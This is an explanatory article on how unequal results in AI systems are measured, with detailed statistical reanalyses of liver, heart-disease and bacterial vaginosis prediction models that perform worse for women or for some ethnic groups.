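# Documented cases of discriminatory AI outputs in medicine, hiring and image generation

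## How unequal results in AI systems are defined and measured

An AI system produces unequal results when its outputs change with a person's sex or race, or when its mistakes affect one group more than another. Researchers and journalists have documented such results in many fields. Some of the best-recorded cases are in medicine, hiring and image generation, where the systems include models that predict disease, software that sorts job applicants and text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions.

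People often call unequal results "bias", a word with two meanings. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is off in one direction on average. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on fair machine learning, gives the example of a delivery forecast that is always a few hours early. In public debate, bias usually means a difference between social groups that people find objectionable. Researchers can measure this difference, but whether it amounts to discrimination depends on whether it is justified and whether it does harm, which no statistic can settle.

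### From examples to decisions

Most of these systems learn from examples. A developer collects records of past cases. Each record has inputs, such as a patient's age and blood results or the words of a résumé, and a label, which is the outcome the model has to predict, such as a recorded diagnosis or a past hiring decision. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. The developer hopes the same patterns hold for people outside the data.

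The label a model is trained to predict is often a proxy, a stand-in for something nobody recorded. For example, a company that wants to find good employees has only its managers' performance reviews, and a court that wants to predict crime has only arrests. A model trained on a proxy learns the managers' prejudices or the habits of the police along with what the developer cares about. *Introduction* treats this as an especially serious source of error because a skewed label is guaranteed to skew the predictions.

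Inputs can also contain proxies. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, for instance, marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". Deleting the column for sex achieves little if other columns carry the same information. *Classification*, a later chapter of the textbook, shows how many features, each barely correlated with sex, can together predict it accurately, and it cites a model that predicted sex from photographs of the retina.

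For each new person, the model computes a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that one can read as a probability. A score above a threshold becomes a "yes" decision, and a score below it becomes a "no". *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows how the right threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and misses do. In the simplest case, where only mistakes do harm, the best threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a missed diagnosis does four times the harm of a false alarm, a doctor should act on any risk above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

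### Four ways to count mistakes

Plain accuracy, the share of all people the model gets right, hides a great deal. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that calls everybody healthy is 98% accurate and useless. Four other measures do better:

- The **false negative rate** is the share of people who have the condition whom the model calls healthy. In medicine this is underdiagnosis. Models that screen for liver disease, for example, have missed ill women more often than ill men.
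- The **false positive rate** is the share of people without the condition whom the model says have it.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the model gets right. The useless model above scores 50%, since it gets every healthy patient right and every ill patient wrong.
- **AUC** (area under the curve) is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC needs no threshold, so it describes how well the scores rank people and says nothing about the decisions that follow.

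Whether a false positive or a false negative harms an applicant depends on which outcome the system counts as positive. In hiring, a false negative is a qualified applicant who is rejected. In lending, the positive outcome is usually default, so an applicant wrongly refused a loan is a false positive.

### A worked example

A hypothetical clinic has two groups of 1,000 patients and a model that gives only two scores, 10% and 90%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, meaning that one in ten low scorers and nine in ten high scorers have the disease. The clinic sets its threshold at 50% for everyone.

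| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 250 (225 ill, 25 healthy) | 100 (90 ill, 10 healthy) |
| Low score | 750 (75 ill, 675 healthy) | 900 (90 ill, 810 healthy) |
| Share who are ill (base rate) | 30% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False negative rate | 75 of 300 = 25% | 90 of 180 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 25 of 700 = 3.6% | 10 of 820 = 1.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.7% | 74.4% |

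The model is equally accurate for both groups, but it misses half of the ill patients in Group B and a quarter of those in Group A, a gap of 25 percentage points. Balanced accuracy shows only part of this gap, at 11.3 points lower for Group B. Healthy patients in Group A get false alarms more often, with a false positive rate 2.4 points higher than in Group B.

The clinic used the same threshold for both groups, and a given score meant the same risk in each. The gap arises because the groups have different base rates, the share of people who have the disease. Fewer people in Group B have high scores, so a larger share of its cases occurs among people with low scores.

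Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are a poor test of discrimination. Their example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. A model they fitted to those records ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups (AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants). With the same 25% risk threshold for both groups, the model's false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants.

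Equalizing the rates also has a drawback, because the hypothetical clinic would flag more healthy patients. To lower Group B's false negative rate to 25%, it would have to find 45 more ill patients, all with low scores that do not distinguish them from healthy patients. It would have to flag 450 low scorers at random to find them, and 405 of those would be healthy.

The underlying conflict is arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ties the quantities together in one equation, where *p* is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of flagged people who really have the condition:

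$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

If PPV is equal in two groups (it is 90% in both groups at the clinic) but the base rate *p* differs, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores in general, with exceptions only for perfect prediction and equal base rates. The result applies equally to human judges and software.

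This excuses an unequal model less than it may seem to. *Classification* argues that error rates still show who is harmed by the mistakes, and that publishing them gives developers a reason to collect better data. The excuse also depends on the labels being accurate. If doctors had overlooked the disease in Group B for years, the 18% would be an undercount, and every figure in that column would be wrong.

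Different base rates do not always produce different error rates. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, distinguish several situations that look alike from outside. At the invented clinic, the same signs mean the same risk in both groups, and only the mix of patients differs. In a second situation, the disease looks identical in every ill patient but is rarer in one group. A model without access to group membership then has equal error rates in both groups, but the same score corresponds to a different risk in each. In a third, the disease is equally common in both groups but produces different signs. A single model that ignores group membership is then not the best available for each group, and adding that information should help. The remedy differs in each situation, so the size of a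 gap is not enough to choose one.

### Allocative and representational harm

Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as care or a job, from a group. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) divides it into lost opportunity and economic loss. Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes a group or leaves it out, as when an image generator draws every nurse as a woman.

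Representational harm need not have an identifiable victim. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) say it concerns the standing of a whole group, and mention image searches for "doctor" that returned more men than women. It is also harder to define and measure than allocative harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) attributes conceptual confusion and invalid measurements to loose definitions. The review *Measuring What Matters* (2025) also found fewer measures of representational harm, with 104 compared with 198 for allocative harm.

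The two kinds of harm can reinforce each other, since stereotypes help people justify unequal treatment. Some findings fit neither category yet. A research model that performs worse for women hasn't caused anyone to be denied care if no hospital uses it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) has a separate category for this, "capability fairness", which covers performance gaps on a task whether or not anyone has traced them to a real-world outcome. In many clinical findings, the gap is real but the harm is a prediction about what would happen if someone used the model.

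### Three kinds of evidence

**Comparing error rates by group.** Researchers run the model on people whose outcome is on record and calculate the error rates separately for each group, such as women and men. This is the most direct way to learn whose illness a model misses, but it does not show why. It also treats the recorded outcome as the truth, so a model that repeats doctors' past oversights will look accurate. Pfohl and colleagues add that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real disparities between groups, and that the comparison itself can fail when the data cover only a selected part of the population, such as people who managed to see a specialist. They recommend stating assumptions about how the data arose and reweighting the records to compare similar patients.

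In a **swap test**, a researcher changes only the name, sex or race in an input and compares the outputs. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered the method in the 1970s to study how sellers and landlords treated minority home seekers. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a later experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

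A swap test changes one detail, such as a name or a patient's sex, and keeps everything else the same. Any consistent difference in the results must come from that detail, which makes this the strongest evidence of cause. Because a chatbot may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, researchers have to repeat each pair many times. It is less clear what the detail conveyed. An employer may read a name as a sign of social class as well as race, or may not notice it at all. The test probably also understates discrimination, because it holds constant things like neighbourhood, through which race also affects decisions. Nor does it have a correct answer to compare the results with. If a chatbot recommends a scan for a man but not for an otherwise identical woman, the test does not show whether he got too much care, she got too little, or sex really does change the medical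 risk. According to the chapter, passing the test does not prove that a system is fair.

Researchers measure bias in image generators by generating many pictures from one description and counting the apparent sex or race of the people in them. They often cannot count errors, because no single picture of "a surgeon" is correct. The size of the disparity depends on what the counts are compared with. If 90% of the generated surgeons look like men, women are 40 percentage points short of an even split, but only 15 points short of their share of a workforce in which 75% of surgeons are men. Only the second comparison shows bias amplification in the everyday sense, which means that the output is more skewed than the profession. The counts can also be compared with the training data, but outsiders often cannot see it.

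Counting outputs can show that a skew exists, but not where in the system it arose. Choosing what to compare the counts with is partly a moral decision, because it depends on whether pictures should match the world as it is. Another weakness is that someone has to judge sex or race from a face. Katzman and colleagues list treating social groups as fixed and visible in this way among the harms of image-tagging systems. They found versions of all three methods in that field, along with two others, and concluded that none is definitive. Each method can measure several harms, so researchers have to specify which one they are measuring.

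### Small samples and repeated tests

A rate computed from a dozen people is unstable. Group A's false negative rate was 25%, from 75 missed patients out of 300. The 95% confidence interval, a standard range of plausible values for the true rate, is about 20% to 30%. Three missed patients out of 12 also make 25%, but the interval is about 5% to 57%, and one more miss would raise the rate to 33%. A medical dataset with thousands of records can still contain only a dozen ill patients from one minority group.

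Small samples can hide real gaps as easily as they can produce false ones. If the clinic had 12 ill patients in each group and missed three in one and six in the other, the miss rates would again be 25% and 50%. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.4, meaning that if the model treated the groups alike, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 40% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" in a small study is therefore weak evidence that a model treats people equally.

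Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05. When no real difference exists, about one test in twenty will still be significant by chance. Fairness studies tend to run many tests, which makes such false positives more likely. Checking five models on four measures takes 20 comparisons, and if the tests are independent and no real gap exists, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the 20 comparisons needs a p-value below 0.0025. The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect, especially in small groups.

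## Liver and heart disease models that miss more women

In *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms* (2022), Straw and Wu rebuilt four kinds of model that predict liver disease from blood tests. All four missed a larger share of ill women than of ill men. The models came from published research, and the study did not test any product that hospitals use.

The data came from the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, a public collection that many researchers have used to test such models. It covers 583 patients from Andhra Pradesh, 441 men and 142 women, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *ILPD (Indian Liver Patient Dataset)* page. Each record gives the patient's age, sex, eight blood measurements and whether they were diagnosed with liver disease, as 416 were. Earlier papers reported accuracies above 70% on these records. Straw and Wu looked at 30 studies of algorithms that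 screen for liver disease, and none discussed sex differences, according to Medical Xpress' *Gender bias revealed in AI tools screening for liver disease* (2022).

Of the four classifiers, logistic regression adds up the inputs with fixed weights and turns the sum into a probability. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. A support vector machine draws a boundary between ill and healthy patients, and naive Bayes treats each measurement as a separate piece of evidence. Straw and Wu trained each classifier on 70% of the data, tested it on the other 30%, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The table gives the differences between the sexes in percentage points.

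| Classifier | False negative rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | False negative rate after "sex-balancing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | women 21.0 higher | men 7.4 higher | women 3.0 lower | women 12.9 higher |
| Logistic regression | women 24.1 higher | men 18.2 higher | men 2.9 lower | women 29.2 higher |
| Support vector machine | women 2.6 higher | men 7.4 higher | men 3.0 lower | men 4.6 higher |
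| Naive Bayes | women 19.3 higher | men 8.2 higher | men 2.7 lower | women 19.8 higher |

Overall accuracy barely differed by sex because the models missed more ill women but raised more false alarms about healthy men. Medical Xpress gives miss rates of 44% for women and 23% for men, which matches the random forest's gap. The support vector machine was the most accurate of the four models and had the smallest gap, but its gap grew to 20 points, similar to the others, when Straw and Wu used only the five most useful inputs.

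The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Straw and Wu calculated significance across the 100 runs, which exaggerates it because every run draws on the same patients. But even if each of the dataset's 92 ill women and 324 ill men is counted only once, a difference between 44% and 23% has a p-value well below 0.001.

### The attempted repair

Women make up only 24% of the records, so under-representation was the obvious possible cause of the gap. Straw and Wu added synthetic records of women until the data held 595 patients of each sex, then retrained the models. Overall accuracy rose by three to four points for every classifier. The gap between women and men in missed illness shrank to 13 points for the random forest and reversed for the support vector machine, but it stayed at about 20 points for naive Bayes and widened to 29 for logistic regression.

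Even the gain in accuracy is doubtful, because the mix of patients had changed. A model that called every woman healthy could have been correct for about 61% of women in the data before sex-balancing, and would have been correct for about 69% in the sex-balanced data. Logistic regression's accuracy for women rose by only about four points, from 73.3% to 77.7%.

### How oversampling changed the base rates

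The synthetic patients came from SMOTE, a widely used method of oversampling. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, describe the rule. SMOTE picks a real record $x_i$ from the class that is short of examples, picks one of its nearest neighbours $x_j$ in the same class, and places a new record at a random point on the line between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

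For example, a synthetic healthy patient based on two healthy patients aged 40 and 50 might be 43, with blood results that are also 30% of the way from the first patient's to the second's.

Straw and Wu used SMOTE twice. The data had 167 healthy patients and 416 ill ones, so they first added synthetic healthy patients until the two groups were equal. They then added synthetic women until there were as many women as men. Their table of patient counts shows how this changed the share of each sex who were ill.

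| Version of the data | Women who are ill | Men who are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 92 of 142 (65%) | 324 of 441 (73%) |
| Healthy class oversampled | 92 of 237 (39%) | 324 of 595 (54%) |
| "Sex-balanced" | 187 of 595 (31%) | 324 of 595 (54%) |

The first step multiplied the number of healthy women by 2.9 and the number of healthy men by 2.3. Straw and Wu don't discuss the difference. It may come from the column for sex, which they coded as 0 or 1. SMOTE blends that column along with the blood results, so a synthetic patient made from a man and a woman gets a fraction for sex, and software that drops the decimals would change every such fraction to 0. The second step equalized the number of women and men but not the share who were ill. Of the 358 women it added, 263 were healthy.

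A model that sees sex as an input could learn from these data that women are healthier. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{ill} \mid \text{results})}{P(\text{healthy} \mid \text{results})} = \frac{\text{number ill}}{\text{number healthy}} \times \frac{P(\text{results} \mid \text{ill})}{P(\text{results} \mid \text{healthy})}$$

where the counts are those for the patient's own sex. Suppose that a man and a woman have the same inconclusive blood results, equally common in ill and healthy people. The last fraction is then 1, and each patient's risk is simply the share of their sex who are ill. With a threshold of 50%, a model trained on the original records would call both of them ill, at 65% and 73%. After the healthy class is oversampled, it would call the man ill at 54% and the woman healthy at 39%. To count as ill, she would now need results that are at least 1.6 times as common in ill people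 as in healthy ones. In the sex-balanced data she would need results 2.2 times as common.

This explanation is an inference from the patient counts, and Straw and Wu do not propose it. They also do not make clear whether the first experiment used the original records or the version with extra healthy patients, since both are "unbalanced" by sex. The reported error rates suggest it used the version with extra healthy patients. In the original records, 65% of women and 73% of men were ill, and those error rates would make the random forest about 10 points less accurate for women than for men. In the version with extra healthy patients, 39% of women and 54% of men were ill, and the gap would be about 3 points, which matches the paper. All the ill patients in that version are real, so the miss rates are still based on real people.

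A difference in base rates can by itself make a model miss more ill patients in one group. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated patients with accurate labels in two groups that differed only in how common the disease was, at 7% and 10%. Logistic regression missed 15.8 percentage points more of the ill patients in the group with the lower rate. The odds of illness in that group were 0.68 times those in the other. In the liver data, women's odds were 0.66 times men's in the original records, 0.53 times after the healthy class was oversampled and 0.38 times in the sex-balanced set. The 15.8-point figure does not apply directly to the liver data, because the size of the gap depends on how many patients have scores near the threshold.

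When Straw and Wu chose the five most useful inputs for the random forest from the sex-balanced data, sex was among the top two. They suggest this reflects biological differences in how the disease shows in the blood. A simpler explanation is that sex predicted the label much better in the balanced data, where women's and men's rates of illness differed by 23 percentage points, than in the original records, where they differed by 9.

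If base rates were the whole cause, sex-balancing should have widened the gap for every classifier, but the gap widened clearly only for logistic regression. A second side effect of oversampling may explain why. Synthetic patients closely resemble the real ones they were made from, so if a researcher creates them before splitting the data, near-copies of training patients end up in the test set. About half of the ill women in the sex-balanced data (95 of 187) were synthetic. Random forests and support vector machines, whose gaps narrowed or reversed, are flexible enough to recognize near-copies, while logistic regression and naive Bayes are much less so. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE make the mistake of resampling the whole dataset before splitting it.

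The wider evidence on oversampling and fairness is thin and gives the inference little support. Intharah and colleagues found five studies that measured the gap between groups both with and without oversampling. Four found no harm and the fifth had mixed results. The liver data are unusual, though, because SMOTE added healthy patients. Researchers usually use it to add ill ones, which makes a model more likely to diagnose disease.

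The effect of oversampling on predicted risk is better established. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict ovarian cancer in women with a tumour, a fifth of whom had cancer. With a 50% threshold, an uncorrected model found about 30% of the cancers. Oversampling raised this to about 70%, but so did lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 19%, the share of training patients with cancer. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method, and the models trained on resampled data greatly overstated each woman's risk. In the liver data, oversampling added healthy patients, so it would lead a model to understate the risk of disease.

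Reweighting does target the share of each group who are ill. It gives some records more influence during training, so that illness is equally common in both groups. In the simulation by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighting cut the 15.8-point gap to 2.6 points, partly by missing more people in the other group. When a small group really did have more disease, its false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Whether reweighting suits the liver models therefore depends on whether women in the dataset really were ill less often. Straw and Wu cite evidence that doctors are less likely to diagnose alcohol-related liver disease in women. If that happened here, some of the 50 "healthy" women were ill, and the difference in base rates was partly an error in the labels.

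### Heart failure, where the base rates are equal

Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, found a similar gap in data where women and men died at the same rate. Their main dataset covers 299 patients with heart failure, and the label is whether the patient died. In it, 34 of the 105 women and 62 of the 194 men died, or 32% of each group.

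They trained random forests on four versions of the data: the original records, a sex-balanced set made with SMOTE, women only and men only. They tried four sets of inputs on each version, for a total of 16 experiments, and ran each experiment 100 times. In 13 of the 16, the false negative rate was significantly higher for women, by 3 to 18 percentage points. Here a false negative is a patient who died although the model predicted survival.

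The gaps on the original records were at the lower end, between 3.5 and 7.5 points. With all the inputs, the model missed 36.0% of the women who died and 28.5% of the men. The women's figure is based on only about ten deaths in each test set. As in the liver study, the significance tests treat 100 reruns on the same patients as independent evidence. If each patient is counted once, the model missed roughly 12 of the 34 women who died and 18 of the 62 men. The p-value is then above 0.5, so a gap this size could easily be chance.

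The 18-point gap appeared only after the attempted fix, which balanced the data by sex. On the balanced data, the model missed 85% of the women who died and 67% of the men. Its reported 78% accuracy for women is possible only if at most about a quarter of the women in that set died, compared with 32% in the original records. Oversampling therefore seems to have created a difference in death rates between women and men that the original data lacked. That difference does not explain why the model also became so much worse for men, since balancing added no male records.

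The other fixes worked little better. Training only on women's data left their false negative rate at 74%, 7 points higher than men's. An algorithm designed to equalize error rates reduced the gap between women and men from 21 points to 20. In a second dataset, on coronary artery disease, the same algorithm cut the gap from 28 points to 19 and lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 82.9%.

Sex-balancing also had unpredictable effects in the coronary data. Random forests trained on the original records had a false negative rate 11 to 13 percentage points higher for women than for men. After sex-balancing, the rate was 7 to 16 points higher for men. The balanced model that used all the inputs missed 5% of ill women, down from 25%, and 12% of ill men.

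Of the 60 papers on heart disease models that Straw and colleagues reviewed in full, only three noted sex differences in performance, and none examined race or ethnicity.

### Weaker warning signs and shared cut-offs

Both papers suggest that the measurements themselves may be less informative about illness in women. The heart failure records offer some support for this. Ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, averaged 31% in men who died and 39% in men who survived. In women the averages were closer, at 38% and 42%. The age difference between patients who died and those who survived was also smaller in women, at under four years compared with eight in men. These contrasts are uncertain too, because only 34 of the women died.

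Doctors face a related problem when they use the same cut-off for both sexes. If a disease raises a blood marker less in women, that cut-off will miss more of them. Straw and colleagues cite research in which the standard criteria for troponin, a protein the heart releases when damaged, missed one in five heart attacks in women. Straw and Wu cite a study in which albumin, a protein made by the liver, predicted death better in men than in women.

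A model can in principle learn a different cut-off for each sex, but some types can do so only crudely. Logistic regression with a column for sex shifts every woman's score by the same amount and still gives each blood test the same weight for women and men. A random forest can use the tests differently for each sex if its training data include enough female patients.

A published AUC can help separate the effect of weak warning signs from the effect of base rates. It compares ill women only with healthy women, so a model that simply scores all women lower will have the same AUC. Straw and Wu report that three of their four classifiers had a lower AUC for women, by 3 to 7 points. But those figures exactly equal the average of the gaps in the two error rates, so they are differences in balanced accuracy at a single threshold, which does depend on base rates. The heart study has the same problem.

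A more direct test is to train a separate model for each sex. Jamalinia, Targher and colleagues (2026) did this in *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, which studied the condition once called non-alcoholic fatty liver disease. Their 446 patients came from a heart clinic in Iran, and ultrasound showed who had a fatty liver. There were 264 women and 182 men, so a shortage of women relative to men cannot explain any worse results for women. The researchers tried eight kinds of classifier for each sex and kept the best.

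The best model for men had an AUC of 0.793, and the best for women had 0.681. The difference matters most when a doctor wants to rule the disease out. At thresholds that caught at least 97% of cases, the men's model flagged 28% of men without the disease, while the women's model flagged 81% of women without it. For grading how severe the disease was, the AUCs for the two sexes were almost the same, at 0.723 and 0.718.

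Jamalinia and colleagues think the women's model lacked the right inputs. The clinic's records did not include pregnancies, breastfeeding, age at first period or hormone treatment, all of which may affect a woman's risk. The researchers also had to assume that every woman aged 50 or over had gone through the menopause. They point out that common scores for fatty liver and liver scarring use the same cut-offs for both sexes, although the best cut-off for one such score, the fatty liver index, appears to be lower in women.

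The explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not test it without the missing data. The records also lacked testosterone levels for men, yet the men's model did better. The test sets were small, with 55 men and 79 women, and the confidence intervals for the two AUCs overlap (0.680 to 0.904 for men, 0.582 to 0.781 for women). A rough calculation from those intervals gives a p-value of about 0.14. The study also does not show whether a separate model is better for women than a shared one, because it compares the women's result with the shared model's score for both sexes together.

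In *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, a model trained on men's health records predicted liver cancer risk with an AUC of 0.927 for men and 0.834 for women. A model trained on women's records had an AUC of 0.838 for women and 0.773 for men. Some warning signs therefore seem to differ by sex, but the model trained on both sexes performed best, which suggests that splitting the data by sex makes predictions worse.

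## Bacterial vaginosis models that differ in accuracy by ethnicity

In *Ethnic disparity in diagnosing asymptomatic bacterial vaginosis using machine learning* (2023), Celeste, Ming and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to detect bacterial vaginosis in women without symptoms. The classifiers generally did best for white women and worst for Asian women, although ethnicity was not an input. Like the liver and heart models, these were research models, not products that clinics use.

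Bacterial vaginosis is a common condition in which other bacteria replace the lactobacilli that dominate most women's vaginas. Women who have it are at higher risk of HIV, other sexually transmitted infections and premature birth. In the follow-up study *Machine learning and Voronoi-based decision boundaries for Bacterial vaginosis* (2026), Celeste, Sokolik and colleagues cite a US survey in which 84% of women with the condition had no symptoms.

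The data came from *Vaginal microbiome of reproductive-age women* (2011), for which Ravel, Gajer and colleagues recruited women in Baltimore and Atlanta. Each woman took two swabs. The researchers sequenced bacterial DNA from one to measure the share of each kind of bacterium. They smeared the other on a slide to obtain a Nugent score, which rates the mix of bacteria seen under a microscope from 0 to 10. Celeste and colleagues used the records of 394 of these women, with the bacterial shares and vaginal pH as inputs and a Nugent score of 7 or more as the label.

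Three of the classifiers were types that Straw and Wu had used on the liver data: logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine. The fourth was a small neural network. Celeste and colleagues split the women into five groups, trained each classifier on four groups and tested it on the fifth, and rotated the groups until each had served as the test set. They did this ten times with different splits. The ranges in the table run from the worst classifier to the best.

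| Group | Women with a positive label | Balanced accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10 of 97 (10%) | 89.6% to 97.5% | 0.867 to 0.975 |
| Black | 42 of 104 (40%) | 91.1% to 94.1% | 0.957 to 0.977 |
| Hispanic | 32 of 97 (33%) | 86.5% to 89.2% | 0.877 to 0.897 |
| Asian | 13 of 96 (14%) | 65.3% to 86.6% | 0.807 to 0.899 |

The type of error also varied by ethnicity. False positive rates were highest for Hispanic women, followed by Black women, and false negative rates were highest for Asian and Hispanic women. A false positive can lead to needless antibiotics, while a false negative leaves the condition untreated.

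Balanced accuracy gives a rough idea of how many cases the models missed. The false negative and false positive rates add up to twice the gap between balanced accuracy and 100%, so at a balanced accuracy of 65.3% they add up to 69.4%. False positives were relatively rare among Asian women, so the worst classifier probably missed eight or nine of the 13 Asian women with a positive label.

### Why average precision favours groups with more cases

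Average precision puts Black women first. Precision is the share of flagged women who really have a positive label, the quantity called PPV in Chouldechova's equation. Recall is the share of positive women whom the model flags, or 1 minus the false negative rate. To calculate average precision, one ranks the women by score and lowers the threshold one woman at a time:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

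Here $R_n$ and $P_n$ are the recall and precision after $n$ women. Recall rises only when the next woman is a positive case, so the sum is the average of the precision at each positive case.

Suppose a model ranks five women, and the two positive women come first and third. Precision is 1 at the first positive woman and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83. If the number of healthy women doubles, with each added woman scoring the same as one already there, the second positive woman drops to fourth place. Precision there falls to 2/4, which lowers average precision to 0.75. The AUC stays at 0.83 because the model distinguishes positive women from healthy ones as well as before.

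The base rate of bacterial vaginosis in these data is about four times as high for Black women as for white women. If a model missed 10% of positive women and raised false alarms for about 5% of healthy women in every group, its precision would be 92% for Black women and 67% for white women. Even random scores would give an average precision of about 0.40 for Black women and 0.10 for white women in a large sample. Black women's top ranking on average precision is therefore weak evidence that the models work best for them.

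White and Asian women had similar base rates, so average precision is a fairer comparison between them. The classifiers still did worse for Asian women, but the gap was smaller than in balanced accuracy. The best average precision for Asian women even matched the best for Hispanic women, who had more than twice the base rate. The classifiers thus seem to have ranked Asian women fairly well, and part of the problem may be a threshold that was too high for them, which would lower balanced accuracy but not average precision. This remains a guess because Celeste and colleagues varied the inputs and the training data but not the threshold.

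### How much depends on 23 women

The comparison between white and Asian women is based on only 10 positive cases among white women and 13 among Asian women. One more missed case raises the false negative rate by 10 percentage points for white women and by about 8 for Asian women. Each test set contained only two positive cases among white women, so missing one meant a false negative rate of 50% for that group. As in the liver and heart studies, repeated runs reuse the same patients, so the total remains 23 positive cases.

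The best balanced accuracies correspond to about three missed cases among the 13 Asian women and none among the 10 white women, a difference with a p-value of 0.23 by Fisher's exact test. The lowest balanced accuracies, which seem to belong to the random forest in both groups, correspond to eight or nine missed cases among the Asian women and about two among the white women. The p-value is then 0.09 for eight missed cases or 0.04 for nine, without correcting for having picked the worst of four classifiers.

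The results for Hispanic women involve more cases but are also inconclusive, because chance could easily produce the difference between them and Black women. If false positives and false negatives were equally common, the best balanced accuracy for Hispanic women would mean about 10 mistakes among 97 women, compared with about six among 104 Black women.

Celeste and colleagues warn that their results may not generalize because the dataset is small, and that the few positive cases among Asian and white women may undermine the statistics. They maintain that the models still show discrepancies between groups. That is a fair description of these 394 women, but more data is needed to tell whether it holds for Asian women in general.

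### Few cases or different bacteria

Celeste and colleagues conclude that a shortage of positive cases could explain only part of the gap, and they suggest that differences in healthy vaginal bacteria may also contribute. Black and Hispanic women supplied 74 of the 97 positive cases, so the classifiers learned to recognize the condition mostly from them. But the models performed best for white women, who had even fewer positive cases than Asian women.

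Ravel and colleagues sorted the women's bacteria into five types of community. A different species of *Lactobacillus* dominates each of four types, and the fifth is a diverse mixture with fewer lactobacilli. About 90% of white women and 80% of Asian women had one of the four *Lactobacillus* types, compared with about 60% of Black and Hispanic women.

This could explain why so few white cases were enough. If nearly all healthy white women have plenty of lactobacilli, a woman without them stands out. Asian women were spread more evenly across the five types, and Celeste and colleagues found no single bacterium that clearly separated positive from negative Asian women, though several did so for white women. If this explanation is right, the signs of the condition differ between the groups, which is one of the situations that Pfohl and colleagues distinguish.

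The explanation works less well for the other two groups. Celeste and colleagues attribute the weaker results for Black and Hispanic women to the diverse community type, which they say most of these women have. But in Ravel and colleagues' published counts, 40% of Black women and 38% of Hispanic women had it. Those shares are almost the same, yet the models had a higher balanced accuracy for Black women than for Hispanic women.

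### The Nugent score as a label

The models are trained to predict the Nugent score, which may be wrong for some groups. Nugent, Krohn and Hillier (1991), in *Reliability of diagnosing bacterial vaginosis is improved by a standardized method*, based the score on three shapes of bacteria on a smear: lactobacilli, small rods and curved rods. A woman with few lactobacilli and many of the other two gets a high score. The score therefore measures much the same thing as the models' inputs, so predicting it well does not show that a woman is ill.

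The number of women with the diverse community type was close to the number with a positive label in every group:

| Group | Diverse community type | Positive label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10 | 10 |
| Black | 42 | 42 |
| Hispanic | 37 | 32 |
| Asian | 19 | 13 |

Some women with plenty of lactobacilli also had high scores, but the high base rates among Black and Hispanic women largely reflect how common the diverse type of bacterial community is. Ravel and colleagues find it implausible that so many Black and Hispanic women without symptoms are unhealthy, and conclude that such communities appear normal in these groups.

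The label may mark some healthy Black and Hispanic women as ill. If so, a model that matches the label repeats the error, and the high accuracy for Black women partly measures how closely the models reproduce an overdiagnosis. Ravel and colleagues did not prove this. They sampled each woman once and did not follow her health, and a woman without symptoms may still have a higher risk of infection. Data on later infections or premature births would be needed to settle the question.

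In the follow-up, Celeste and colleagues make the doubtful claim that researchers validated the Nugent score on predominantly European cohorts. The smears used for the score came from pregnant women at several centres, who were apparently participants in the US Vaginal Infections and Prematurity study. According to *Trichomonas vaginalis associated with low birth weight and preterm delivery* (1997), that study enrolled 5,241 Black, 4,226 Hispanic and 4,349 white women. The full cohort was less than a third white, though the women whose smears were used may have been a different mix.

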